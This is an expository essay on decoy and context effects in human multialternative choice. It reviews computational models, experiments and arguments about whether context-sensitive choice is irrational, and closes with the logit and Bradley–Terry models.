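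The similarity effect comes from shifts in attention. Two similar options gain support at the same moments and split the wins between them, while the dissimilar option gains support at other moments and shares its wins with neither. The compromise effect combines these shifts with inhibition between options. The middle option and each extreme strongly inhibit each other, so support for the two extremes tends to rise and fall together. The extremes therefore split their wins, which gives the middle option an advantage.

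The explanation of the attraction effect requires support to go below zero, which critics find implausible. Usher, Elhalal and McClelland (2008), in *The neurodynamics of choice, value-based decisions, and preference reversal*, treat support as the firing rate of neurons, which cannot be negative. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, reply that neurons can fall below their threshold level of firing. They also describe an awkward prediction that Tsetsos, Usher and Chater derived from the theory. Adding an even worse laptop next to the decoy should boost the decoy, which would then inhibit the target and undo the attraction effect.

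### Losses that weigh more than gains

Usher and McClelland proposed the leaky competing accumulator for perceptual choices in 2001 and extended it to preferences in 2004. Support again fades and options again inhibit one another, but similarity makes no difference to the inhibition, and an option with negative support has no effect on the others. In a short time *dt*, the support *y(i)* changes by:

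[−*k* × *y(i)* − *w* × (sum of the other options' positive support) + *I(i)*] × *dt* + noise

Context affects the choice through the input *I(i)*. The chooser compares option *i* with each of the others on the feature being considered, treats each difference as a gain or a loss, and adds their values to a constant. A gain of *x* is worth log(1 + *x*), while a loss of *x* is worth −[log(1 + *x*) + log(1 + *x*)²]. The squared term represents loss aversion.

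With the scores divided by ten, the gains and losses over both features sum to −0.4 for the target, −1.7 for the competitor and −3.0 for the decoy, before adding the constant. The target has only one large disadvantage, its first score against the competitor's. The competitor has two, because the target and the decoy both have much higher second scores. In the same way, a middle option does well because each extreme has a large disadvantage against the other.

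Loss aversion explains shopping better than it explains judgments about suspects or shapes. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, point out that all three effects also appeared when students judged suspects and rectangles. A shopper who takes the laptop with the smaller screen gives up something she wants, but a student loses nothing when the testimony against one suspect is weaker than the testimony against another. It is also hard to see what anyone would lose because a rectangle is narrow. If the effects occur where there is nothing to lose, loss aversion cannot be necessary for them.

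Most of the evidence for this argument comes from the experiments with suspects, because the effects with rectangles are small and sometimes reverse. The argument also leaves open whether loss aversion adds to the effect in shops, where people do have something to lose. But the model's arithmetic supports the conclusion. If a loss of *x* is worth −log(1 + *x*), so that it counts as much as an equal gain, the target still leads the competitor by 0.8 to 0.3. Both beat the decoy by ten points in total, but the target does so with two small gains, while the competitor has one large gain and one large loss. Because the logarithm flattens out, the two small gains are worth more than the large gain minus the large loss. Usher and colleagues likewise report that a logarithm without loss aversion can produce some aspects of the attraction and compromise effects.

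### Small differences that count for more

Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote built their own model on the linear ballistic accumulator, which *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) had proposed as a simpler account of quick decisions. Support for each option grows at a constant rate, without inhibition or moment-to-moment noise, until one option reaches the threshold. The only randomness is in the starting points and rates, which vary from one decision to the next.

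In the multiattribute version, the average rate for an option is a constant plus its weighted differences from every other option on every feature:

rate for *i* = constant + sum of exp(−λ × |*u(i)* − *u(j)*|) × (*u(i)* − *u(j)*)

Here *u* is the subjective value of a score, and the exponential is a weight that shrinks as the difference grows. The constant λ can differ between advantages and disadvantages. Suppose λ is 1 for both and *u* is the score divided by ten. A difference of half a point then has a weight of 0.61, and a difference of 2.5 points has a weight of 0.08. The target's two small advantages over the decoy raise its rate by 0.61. The competitor's comparisons with the decoy lower its rate by 0.13, because its larger advantage gets so little weight. The comparisons between target and competitor cancel out.

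Noguchi and Stewart note that this model also has to give disadvantages more weight than advantages to produce the compromise effect. Mathematically, this looks much like loss aversion, but Trueblood and her co-authors interpret the weights as attention to comparisons and do not assume any dislike of losing. The effects with suspects are therefore evidence against explanations that rely on a feeling of loss, but not against every model that gives disadvantages more weight.

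### Counting wins

Noguchi and Stewart's own model, multialternative decision by sampling, needs no measure of how much better one score is than another. A chooser compares two options on one feature, gives the better one a point, and repeats this until one option is far enough ahead. The simplest version counts every possible comparison once:

| Comparison | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
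| Target and competitor | Competitor wins, 60 to 40 | Target wins, 60 to 40 |
| Target and decoy | Target wins, 40 to 35 | Target wins, 60 to 55 |
| Competitor and decoy | Competitor wins, 60 to 35 | Decoy wins, 55 to 40 |

The target has three wins, the competitor two and the decoy one. Without the decoy, the target and competitor would have one each.

This count is simpler than the full model because it assumes that every win is certain and every comparison is equally likely. In the full model, the rate at which an option gains points is calculated by multiplying the probability that the chooser evaluates it on a feature by the probability that it then wins, and adding the results across features. An advantage of 10 percent wins the point half the time, while one of 20 percent almost always does. The target's 60 against the decoy's 55 is an advantage of 9 percent, so it wins that comparison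 39 percent of the time. Its 40 against the decoy's 35 wins 89 percent of the time. This reduces the target's expected total from 3 wins to about 2.3, which is still more than the competitor's 2.

People also evaluate an option more often when its scores are close to those of other options. In the example, Noguchi and Stewart's formula gives the target 38 percent of the evaluations and the competitor 22 percent. The decoy gets the remaining 40 percent but loses most of its comparisons. In a compromise set, every option wins half of its comparisons, and the middle one leads because people evaluate it most. In a similarity set, the two similar options differ too little to win points from each other.

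The scores in these comparisons can also come from memory. In one experiment that Noguchi and Stewart describe, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55 percent chance of 50p and a 15 percent chance of £1.50. The more prices on their receipts fell between those two amounts, the more often they chose the £1.50 gamble. On this account, £1.50 was higher than many of the prices they had just seen, while 50p was not. This account would also explain why decoys have less influence on people who know a product well, since they also compare the options with remembered prices, and comparisons with the decoy become a smaller share of the total.

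### Do people compare one feature at a time?

Comparing options on single features is central to all these models. In Noguchi and Stewart's earlier eye-tracking study, people's eyes moved most often between the two most similar options, as the counting model requires. But eye movements show only where people look, and in most choices nobody knows how each person weighs the features.

Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, avoided that problem with a task that has a correct answer. They showed 112 people at Columbia University two sequences of seven numbers in pairs, one number from each sequence, and paid them for identifying the sequence with the larger sum. They kept the numbers in each sequence the same and changed only which ones appeared together. In one condition, each number appeared with one of similar size, such as 21 with 24 and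 83 with 86. In the others, they shifted the order of one sequence, so that 21 might appear with a much larger number.

People were most accurate when the paired numbers were close. The pairing would not have mattered if they had totalled each sequence separately, so people compare piece by piece even when everything is in the same unit and personal taste plays no part. Mezzadri and Woodford considered two reasons why large differences might cause errors. People may distort them, for example by giving a gap of 40 less than twice the weight of a gap of 20, or they may register them less precisely. Each explanation fitted some participants better than others, and models that combined the two predicted choices best.

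The experiment had no third option, so it tested the comparisons but not the decoy effect itself. Showing the numbers in pairs encouraged people to compare them, and they might have worked differently if they had seen two complete lists. Comparing piece by piece isn't necessarily a flaw, since *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that responding to context can bring better results on average.

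### Which model fits best?

Noguchi and Stewart recruited 503 people online to choose among products such as mouthwash and light bulbs, and dropped 150 who had picked a clearly inferior option in a test question. The remaining 353 showed all three context effects. Decision field theory predicted the attraction effect well but underestimated the other two. The ballistic and counting models predicted the compromise effect well but underestimated the attraction effect and, to a lesser extent, the similarity effect. The researchers could not distinguish the three models on a measure of how well each would predict new choices.

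They then checked the models against a longer list of findings from earlier theoretical papers. The counting model accounted for almost all of them, more than its rivals did. But some of these findings came from experiments that Stewart and his colleagues had designed to test the idea of counting, and the rivals had not been built to handle prices remembered from a receipt. In *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice*, Turner, Schley and colleagues complain more generally that researchers have rarely fitted these models to data rigorously enough to test their mechanisms.

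### Mapping the decoy's position

The three classic decoys occupy only a few of the positions a third option could take. In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) drew decoys from a wide range of gambles. Participants saw three gambles for eight seconds, then one disappeared and they had two seconds to choose between the remaining two. In *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns of context-dependent choice*, decoys changed preferences at every position the researchers tested.

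In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska and colleagues (2020) asked a large group of people to choose among assets that differed in price and quality, and placed decoys throughout the space of possible options. The decoys' effects followed a regular pattern that extended well beyond the three classic positions. They explained this pattern by relative coding, in which people perceive each score relative to the other scores on the same feature and exaggerate the differences. On this view, the attraction, compromise and similarity effects are three regions of one pattern and don't need separate causes.

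A simple rule of this kind shows how relative coding can help a target. Suppose people convert each score *x* into 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − *m*)/5)), where *m* is the average score on that feature. The converted value changes fastest near the average and levels off far from it. With only the target and competitor, both averages are 50 and both options have a total value of 1. The decoy lowers the first average to 45 and raises the second to about 52. The target's weak first score is now much closer to average, so its converted value rises a lot. The competitor's strong first score gains little because its converted value was already near the maximum. The target's total becomes 1.11 and the competitor's becomes 1.04.

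### Does a third option's overall value matter?

Another kind of relative coding depends only on the decoy's overall value, not on its position. Neuroscientists have found that a sensory neuron's response often depends on the activity of the neurons around it, and some think the brain codes value in a similar way. Under divisive normalization, an option's coded value is its value divided by the sum of a constant and the values of all the options.

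Suppose two snacks are worth 10 and 8 to someone, and the constant is zero. If a third snack is worth 2, the coded values of the first two are 0.50 and 0.40. If the third is worth 7, they are 0.40 and 0.32. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so with the same amount of noise the person will choose the worse of the two more often. But dividing both values by the same number never changes which is larger, so this form of normalization can make choices less consistent but cannot explain why a decoy helps one of two equally good options.

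Kenway Louie and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more indifferent between two good options when a third was more valuable. Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2020, and Ryan Webb, Paul Glimcher and Louie replied that normalization does influence such choices. Chau and colleagues had reported the opposite effect in 2014. Their participants chose the better of two gambles more often when a third gamble, shown on the screen but unavailable, was valuable. Gluth and colleagues attributed this to statistical artefacts. Chau and colleagues replied in 2020 that the effect was robust for hard choices and tended to reverse for easy choices.

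Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed five of the disputed datasets, with 144 participants in all. They looked at trials that offered the same pairs of gambles without a third. People still did better on the pairs that had appeared with a valuable third gamble in other trials, so something about the pairs themselves had made them easier.

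The reason was that participants tended to add a gamble's prize and probability instead of multiplying them. For example, one choice might be between a 90 and an 80 percent chance of £1, and another between a 50 and a 30 percent chance of 50p. In both, the better gamble is worth 10p more on average. But for someone who adds, the first pair differs by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, so the second choice is easier. All the participants had faced the same set of trials, so any chance correlation between easy pairs and valuable third gambles affected everyone.

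After allowing for this, Cao and Tsetsos found no effect of the third gamble's expected value. When they recalculated value in the way participants seemed to, a more valuable third gamble made people slightly less accurate, the same direction Louie had reported. But this effect may be a by-product of ordinary decoy effects, which depend on the third gamble's position relative to the other two. An inferior third gamble close to the better option made people choose that option more often, and a superior one made them choose it less often. A model that gives less weight to the lower score in each comparison reproduced both patterns without normalizing overall value.

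### Time spent on each comparison

In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues use attention to explain why decoy effects sometimes vanish or reverse. In their model, a person compares two options on one feature at a time. Each moment of the comparison adds the difference in scores to the support for the higher-scoring option and subtracts it from the support for the other. Every comparison is equally likely to come next, but some last longer. In one version, the average duration is exp(−λ × difference), so people spend longer comparing similar scores. In another, it is log(1 + λ × difference), so they spend longer comparing dissimilar ones.

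The table applies these rules to the standard example, with λ set to 5, as in the researchers' simulations, and differences measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows the average support, in score points, that each option gains from its comparisons with the decoy. The comparisons between target and competitor cancel out.

| Longest comparisons | Target's gain | Competitor's gain | Expected result |
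|---|---|---|---|
| None, all equal | 10.0 | 10.0 | No effect |
| Between similar scores | 7.8 | 0.1 | Attraction |
| Between dissimilar scores | 2.2 | 11.9 | Repulsion |

The version that favours similar scores also produces the compromise and similarity effects. In these cases, the average support for all three options stays level, but the target's support fluctuates more, so the target is more likely to reach the threshold first.

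To test this, the researchers asked people to choose among businesses rated by two financial advisers. Before each choice, participants identified either the two most similar or the two least similar ratings from each adviser. With attraction decoys, the target's relative share was 55 percent after people looked for similar ratings and 47 percent after they looked for dissimilar ones. The 47 percent is only weak evidence of the predicted reversal, because its 95 percent interval ran from 42 to 51 percent. With compromise decoys, the shares were 62 and 56 percent. The model had predicted a reversal there too, but none appeared.

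Another possible explanation for the attraction result is that some participants favoured the business whose numbers stood out. The correct pair of ratings stayed coloured while people made their choice. When they had looked for similar ratings, the colour marked the target and the decoy, never the competitor. When they had looked for dissimilar ratings, it marked the competitor's ratings from both advisers. A later version of *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* raises the total number of participants in such experiments from 317 to 887.

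Position on the screen may explain the failed prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the compromise effect after looking for dissimilar ratings appeared only when the target was in the middle row, next to both of its rivals. Similarly, in data on rectangles shown side by side, Trueblood and colleagues found that the target's relative share with compromise decoys ranged from 41 to 59 percent depending on the order, and was highest with the target in the middle. They can reproduce such patterns by making comparisons between neighbours more frequent.

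### Reversals and fast answers

Most of the older models were built to produce the three effects, and they have trouble explaining repulsion. In the counting model, a dominated decoy never takes a point from its target, so the target should fall behind only if people spend an unusual amount of time comparing the decoy with the competitor. The leaky accumulator has the same problem, because the target has no disadvantage against a decoy it dominates. Neither model accounts for where the options are on the screen, so neither can explain why moving the same rectangles from a row to a triangle changes the result.

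The ballistic model is more flexible. Critics had complained that small changes in the scores could make it predict a reversed attraction effect, and Noguchi and Stewart repeated the complaint in 2018 because nobody had found one. The experiments with rectangles in a triangle, published that same year, did find one. But the model has no rule for how arranging the options in a triangle changes the weights, so it does not predict whether the effect will reverse.

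The ballistic model also has trouble explaining response times. In Liu and Trueblood's experiments on small paid jobs, the fastest answers favoured the competitor and slower ones favoured the target. The basic model cannot produce this switch within one person because each rate stays fixed throughout a decision, which gives the option with the higher average rate the advantage in both quick and slow answers. Evans and colleagues had to let the rates change during a decision to fit their results with rectangles shown one after another.

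Decision field theory does better because inhibition takes time to build up. Until then, the decoy mainly takes support from the target it resembles, which can give the competitor an early lead. This also fits reports that time pressure weakens the attraction effect. Divisive normalization makes no prediction about timing unless someone adds a process that turns coded values into a decision. Trueblood and colleagues have developed a version of their attention model that researchers can fit to choices and response times together.

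## Would a chooser who ignored context choose better?

These models describe how a third option changes a choice, but most leave open whether the change is a mistake. No decoy could sway a chooser who judged each option separately, but she would also learn nothing from comparing the options, so she might choose worse than someone who did. Whether she gains or loses depends mainly on how precisely she can judge each option on its own and on how the third option came to be included.

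### Money pumps and planted decoys

The usual argument for consistency is that it protects people from exploitation. A money pump is a series of trades that each seem worthwhile but together leave a person with what she started with and less money. Suppose the cyclist slightly prefers the second bicycle, at (60, 40), to the first, at (40, 60), when she sees only those two, but prefers the first when she also sees the third, at (35, 55). Suppose too that in either case she would pay £5 to swap the bicycle she has for the one she prefers.

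1. She owns the first bicycle. A dealer offers her the second in exchange for hers and £5, and she accepts.
2. The dealer brings out the third bicycle. She can keep the second, or hand it over with £5 and take either of the others. She takes the first.
3. The dealer puts the third bicycle away and repeats the opening offer.

After each round she owns the same bicycle and is £10 poorer.

The argument assumes that her preference actually reverses, rather than that she just chooses one bicycle a little more often. It also assumes that she judges each offer without remembering the last one or anticipating the next, and that the dealer controls what she sees. In experiments, decoys mostly sway people who are nearly indifferent, and such people would pay very little to swap. She could also stop the money pump by refusing to buy back anything she has traded away, even if her preferences stayed inconsistent.

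Ignoring context would not fully protect her from the money pump either, because she would also need steady preferences. Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one bicycle over another never depend on a third. But if the two are equally likely to be chosen, and she pays £5 to swap whenever the other one appeals to her more, the dealer can keep taking her money without bringing out a third bicycle.

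A shop can profit from a decoy more easily, because it has to sway each customer only once. Suppose it makes £80 on the first bicycle and £50 on the second, and 100 customers split evenly between them, so it earns £6,500. It then displays the third bicycle beside the first, and the split changes to 60:40, roughly the shift that Hasan and colleagues found with consumer goods. The shop earns £6,800, even if nobody buys the third bicycle.

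This assumes that many customers are close to indifferent, that they notice the first bicycle is better than the third, and that displaying the third costs less than £300. The ten customers who switched may not have lost much, because the shop's gain comes from the difference between its profits on the two bicycles.

### What a third option can reveal

Comparing options can help someone who cannot judge them precisely. Suppose every option has a score on each of two attributes and is worth the sum of the two scores. The scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chooser cannot see the scores, but she can see how the options rank on each attribute.

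With two options, each best on one attribute, she has no reason to prefer either. The higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so both options have an expected total of 1. With a decoy added, the order from highest to lowest is competitor, target, decoy on the first attribute and target, decoy, competitor on the second, as with the three bicycles. Three random numbers average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from highest to lowest.

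| Options available | Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Target | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| | Competitor | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Three | Target | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| | Competitor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| | Decoy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The target is now probably better than the competitor, because it ranks second of the three options on its weak attribute, while the competitor ranks last on its own. Over many sets with these ranks, the target has the higher total 80 percent of the time. Someone who avoided the decoy but picked between the other two at random would average a total of 1.125, while someone who used the ranks would average 1.25.

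In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016), the cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and his colleagues derive a simpler version of this result. Suppose three options are equally likely to be the best, and the chooser learns only that the target is better overall than the decoy. Three of the six possible rankings remain, and the target beats the competitor in two of them, so its chance of being better than the competitor rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

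### Combining ranks with rough estimates

Real choosers usually have some idea of how good each option is, as well as how the options rank. The full model therefore gives its chooser two kinds of information about each set of gambles. The first is an estimate of each gamble's worth, calculated as the chance of winning times the prize, plus a random error. The second is the order of the gambles on each feature, which may also contain mistakes. The chooser also knows what kinds of gambles are common, and she combines this knowledge with both kinds of information to pick the gamble with the highest expected value.

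To find that gamble, Howes and colleagues simulated between one and fifty billion sets and recorded each gamble's average true value for every combination of rough calculations and ranks. They then compared the chooser who used both with one who used only the calculations and one who used only the ranks. In one test, every chance of winning was equally likely and prizes averaged 100, so a perfect chooser would have earned 75.7 on average. Ranks added nothing when the calculations contained no error. As the error grew, the chooser who used both lost less than the one who only calculated.

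The chooser who used both also showed the attraction effect, although the researchers had not built it in. The effect was absent when the chooser's calculations were exact, grew as they became noisier, and shrank when the chooser made more mistakes about the ranks. The same model produced compromise and similarity effects.

Howes and colleagues then compared the model with data that the psychologist Douglas Wedell published in 1991. Wedell's participants chose, for example, between an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. One set added a decoy that offered a lower chance of a smaller prize than the first gamble, a 78 percent chance of $10. The other set's decoy, a 62 percent chance of $13, was worse than the second gamble in the same way. About a fifth of the time, people switched gambles between the sets, choosing the target in each. This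 effect disappeared when both gambles beat the decoy.

With three settings adjusted to fit the data, the model's figures were typically within about 1.2 percentage points of Wedell's. Like Wedell's data, it showed no attraction effect when both leading gambles beat the decoy. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model only to how often people chose the competitor in both sets. It then predicted attraction effects in the right conditions, but they were larger than the ones Wedell found.

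This agreement does not show that people are choosing optimally. The researchers point out that many cruder methods of comparing options would produce the same reversals. Results with phantom decoys, which people can see but not choose, are also a problem for the idea that people choose optimally. If the phantom beats the target, the chooser has learned something bad about the target and should choose it less often. Soltani and colleagues found this with gambles, but Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell found the opposite in most of their tests with consumer products. In one experiment, they classified 79 of 262 people as choosing the target more often because of the phantom and 27 as choosing it less often. The other 156 showed little or no clear effect.

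Still, the model undermines the common argument that context effects prove people do not maximize value. Herce Castañón (2022), in *The Effect of Context on Human Decision-Making During Information Integration*, weakens that argument further by showing in simulations that random noise in someone's sense of value is enough to produce choices that break the usual axioms. He also identifies two ways in which people prioritize some of the information about three options, and finds that both reduce the damage from noise at later stages of a decision.

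### When the inference fails

The ranks are useful only to someone who is unsure of the scores. If the cyclist knows that the first bicycle scores exactly 40 and 60 and the second 60 and 40, and weighs the two attributes equally, both bicycles total 100. Seeing a third that totals 90 cannot change either total.

The inference also depends on how the third option got its scores. In the example, the decoy was an independent draw, so the target could have lost to it. A seller who plants a decoy copies the target and makes the copy slightly worse on both attributes. This produces the same ranks almost regardless of how good the target is, so the ranks are little evidence of its quality, and the expected totals of target and competitor stay close to 1. A customer who infers 1.25 for the target overestimates it.

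If the seller always plants the copy beside the worse of the two options, customers who follow it do worse than chance. The worse option has an expected total of about 0.87, compared with 1.13 for the better one and 1 for a random pick between them. A habit of favouring the target would still beat choosing at random overall, as long as fewer than about half of decoys were planted this way and the rest arose by chance.

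Psychologists also add decoys deliberately. In Wedell's experiment, the two leading gambles were always worth about the same, so a participant who had worked this out would have had no reason to favour the target. The model explains his results only if participants treated the gambles as if they had arisen independently, perhaps because options outside the laboratory often do.

Strong trade-offs between attributes also weaken the case. In shops, for example, better products usually cost more. When Howes and colleagues made high prizes go with low chances of winning, the predicted attraction effect changed little until the correlation neared −0.9, then fell sharply and reversed at −1.

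The example also assumed that both attributes matter equally. Suppose instead that a chooser gives the first attribute a share *w* of the total weight and the second the rest. With two options, she should choose the target if *w* is below 1/2. Adding the decoy raises that threshold to 2/3. The decoy gives her evidence about how good the options are on each attribute, but not about how much she should care about either. If the cyclist knows only the ranks and cares more than twice as much about lightness as about value for money, she should choose the second bicycle whether or not the third is there.

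### Better or worse than expected

Context can also affect choice through a person's expectations. In *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017) propose that an option is attractive to the extent that it exceeds the chooser's expectations. In their model, the chooser treats the options' scores on each attribute as samples from a population whose average she does not know. She considers the options one at a time in random order and updates her estimate of that average after each. An option's value on an attribute is how much it raises or lowers her estimate, and she adds these values up across attributes.

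For example, suppose she expects a reward of 0 and sees a reward of 10 followed by one of 6. With one of the settings the researchers used, the 10 raises her estimate by about 9.1, so its value is about 9.1. The 6 is then less than she expects and lowers her estimate by about 1.5, so its value is about −1.5.

The model produces attraction, similarity and compromise effects under suitable settings. The effects disappear when rewards vary so much that a single reward provides little information about the average. Uncertainty makes context effects larger in the model of Howes and colleagues, but there it comes from mistakes in calculating what an option is worth rather than from the spread of rewards.

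Rigoli and colleagues base their model on normative principles, because Bayes' rule is the correct way to estimate an average from samples. But that does not make choosing the most surprising option a good way to get rewards. If the chooser in the example sees the 6 first, she values it at about 5.5. She then expects a lot, so she values the 10 at only about 2.2 and would tend to choose the smaller reward, although she has seen both amounts. The researchers chose this rule because it fits evidence that people value the same reward less when they expect more, as with an ordinary dish in an excellent restaurant. The rule may describe people well, but it does not give them a reason to let context affect their choices.

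### What decoys cost

The economist Alvin Roth complained in the 1990s that studies of preference reversals did not show how often the reversals happened when one option was worth more than the other. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, tested this for reversals caused by decoys.

In their first experiment, 47 students and staff at the University of Manchester chose among gambles shown as grids of coloured squares. One pair consisted of a 68 percent chance of 25 points, worth 17 on average, and a 20 percent chance of 70 points, worth 14. If the two gambles in a pair were worth the same or differed by 3 points, people chose a gamble more often when it was the target. With differences of 6 or 9 points, being the target had no significant effect.

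In the second experiment, 143 students were given pairs in which one option was worth 0, 20, 100 or 300 percent more than the other. Some saw gambles as grids, some read them as sentences, and some looked for the largest rectangle. The effect was significant in all three tasks when the difference was 20 percent. It shrank as the difference grew, and with sentences it was gone at 300 percent. Some of the significant results at larger differences depended on excluding participants who had often chosen decoys.

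With rectangles, people were right 98.6 percent of the time at the largest difference, but the decoy caused a different kind of mistake. In 31 of their 35 errors, they chose the decoy when its target was the correct answer. The researchers attributed this to inattention.

These results show that a decoy can lead people to choose an option worth less on average, but not that people would do better without decoys. Every set contained a decoy, and it was beside the better option as often as beside the worse one, so the gains and losses could have cancelled out. The choices also had little consequence for participants, who received a flat £7 or course credit.

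Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked whether people who are more easily swayed by decoys choose worse. They gave Wedell's gambles to 150 students at the University of Michigan, who saw each pair of leading gambles twice, once with a decoy favoring one gamble and once with a decoy favoring the other. On average, students reversed their choice to follow the decoy in about 15 percent of pairs. Students who did this more often tended to choose gambles with a higher expected value. An increase of 10 percentage points in the reversal rate was associated with about 6 cents more per gamble (95 percent interval, 3 to 9 cents), on gambles worth about $10.

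Hao and Lewis consider this consistent with the theory of Howes and colleagues, but the way they counted reversals could have produced the link. The leading gambles were worth nearly the same, so students lost value mainly by choosing decoys. A student who chose a decoy in either set of a pair could not have chosen the target in both, as a reversal required. Careless students would therefore have had fewer reversals and lower earnings, even if reversing helped nobody.

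Another 51 students chose among rescue plans with the same numbers, such as a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people or a 30 percent chance of saving 33. They chose the target both times in about 20 percent of pairs, and students who did so more often did not choose plans with a higher expected value. Hao and Lewis suggest there was little room for improvement, since the plans these students chose already had an average expected value of 9.96, compared with about 10 for the leading plans.

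In later experiments, some features of the options had no agreed ranking. In one problem, participants chose which prisoner to release, given each prisoner's motive for robbery, such as paying a gambling debt or buying medicine for a sick child, and his victim's age. If a participant ranks the motives differently from the researchers, the intended decoy may not be worse than its target. Such differences partly explained why the attraction effect varied between people and problems. They also limit what researchers can learn from decoys in moral choices, because a chooser has to decide what counts as better before she can rank the options.

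### Second thoughts

If people favour the target because they have not yet worked out what the options are worth, the effect should fade as they work it out. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tested this in *Fast, Then Slow*, using offers of petrol in Grenoble. Participants had a budget for buying a fixed amount of petrol and kept whatever they did not spend. Each offer showed a price and a quantity but not the price per litre. The decoy offered the same quantity as the target at a higher price, so it was easy to see that the target was the better of the two.

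Participants had 20 seconds and could change their choice at any time. The computer then picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to their choice at that second. If they had not yet chosen by then, it picked an offer at random. They therefore had a reason to choose something quickly and then correct it.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points, then fell to nearly zero by the end. Participants made first choices after about 5 seconds on average and second choices after about 9. In the second experiment, with 198 people, nearly all non-students, the lead fell to about a third of its peak. Changes of mind caused most of the decline. The rest came from slower participants, who were less biased when they made their first choice.

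Choosing the target quickly was sensible. A participant who had not calculated any unit prices could still see that the target was not the worst offer, and if she waited, the computer might give her the decoy. Once she had calculated the prices, she could learn nothing more from the decoy. The effect persisted when the target and competitor cost the same per litre, but then choosing the target lost her no money. Earlier studies in which the attraction effect grew with time mostly covered the first few seconds of a decision, so they are consistent with Gaudeul and Crosetto's finding that the effect rises before it falls.

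Participants could work out which petrol was cheapest by arithmetic, so they could find and correct their mistakes. The researchers accept that their findings are limited to tasks of this kind. A person choosing between two jobs may also change her mind when she thinks longer, but she can't calculate whether her second choice is better than her first.

### When the menu matters in itself

So far, the third option has mattered only as evidence. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described such a case in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak because he fears the kitchen will ruin a steak. When he learns that it also serves snails and frogs' legs, he concludes that the chef is skilled and orders the steak. His tastes have not changed. If he had ignored the rest of the menu, he would have eaten salmon even though he prefers a well-cooked steak.

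The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further, with the example of a dinner guest who must choose between taking the last apple in the bowl and taking nothing. She would like the apple but takes nothing, out of politeness. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple reverses her preference between having the first apple and having nothing, even though she learns nothing about the first apple from it. This breaks the standard consistency conditions. She cares about what her choice leaves for others, and that depends on what else is in the bowl.

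Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A guest may take an apple from a full bowl but refuse the last one out of politeness. An observer who knows only what she took will classify her with shoppers who fall for decoys. If she ignored context, she would either take the last apple or refuse one from a full bowl, and either would be wrong by her own standard.

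A defender of consistency can reply that the guest faces different options in the two cases, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. On this description, she has not reversed any preference, and nobody can pump money from her, since adding or removing an apple changes what she is being offered. But the same method could excuse any context effect. A shopper swayed by a decoy could say he wanted "a bicycle that is clearly better than another one in the shop". To accept her description but reject his, we have to judge which features of a menu are worth caring about, and we cannot do that from the choices alone.

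The shopper might endorse his own description. Simonson found stronger attraction effects among people who expected to justify their choices, and someone buying for a committee may reasonably want an option that is easy to defend. But if the shopper is buying for himself and would be embarrassed to give that reason, the decoy has probably misled him.

This kind of exception cannot arise with questions of fact, because in an inference-based choice the other options can matter only as evidence. Other suspects may help a detective interpret the evidence, for instance by showing him how strong a typical testimony is, but if he already knows exactly what the evidence is worth, he loses nothing by ignoring them. The dinner guest, even with full knowledge of each apple, would still have to count them.

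## Can a model of human preferences leave context out?

Whether or not it is wise to follow a decoy, anyone who wants to predict choices has to know whether decoys will change them. Transport planners forecast how many people will use a new bus route, and chatbot companies estimate which answers people will like. Both usually use models that score each option independently of the others.

### One score per option

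Economists' standard model of choice is the multinomial logit. It gives each option *j* a score *v(j)*, called its utility, and the probability of choosing *j* from a set *S* is:

P(*j* from *S*) = exp(*v(j)*) / (sum of exp(*v(k)*) over every option *k* in *S*)

This is Luce's rule with exp(*v*) as the strength. The score can depend on an option's own price or travel time, but not on anyone else's. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

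P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r(a)* − *r(b)*)))

Here *r* is an option's score, and only the difference between two scores matters. If *a* scores 1.1 more than *b*, the model predicts that people will choose *a* 75 percent of the time. If *b* also scores 1.1 more than *c*, it predicts that they will choose *a* over *c* 90 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. For a hundred options, a hundred scores are enough to predict the choices in all 4,950 pairs.

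### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and the other half take a red bus. The logit model gives the car and the bus the same score, say 0, so each has a strength of exp(0), or 1. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The blue bus must also score 0, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will use each option and that car use will fall from 50 to 33 percent. But drivers would have no reason to stop driving, and the bus passengers would split evenly between the two buses, giving shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent.

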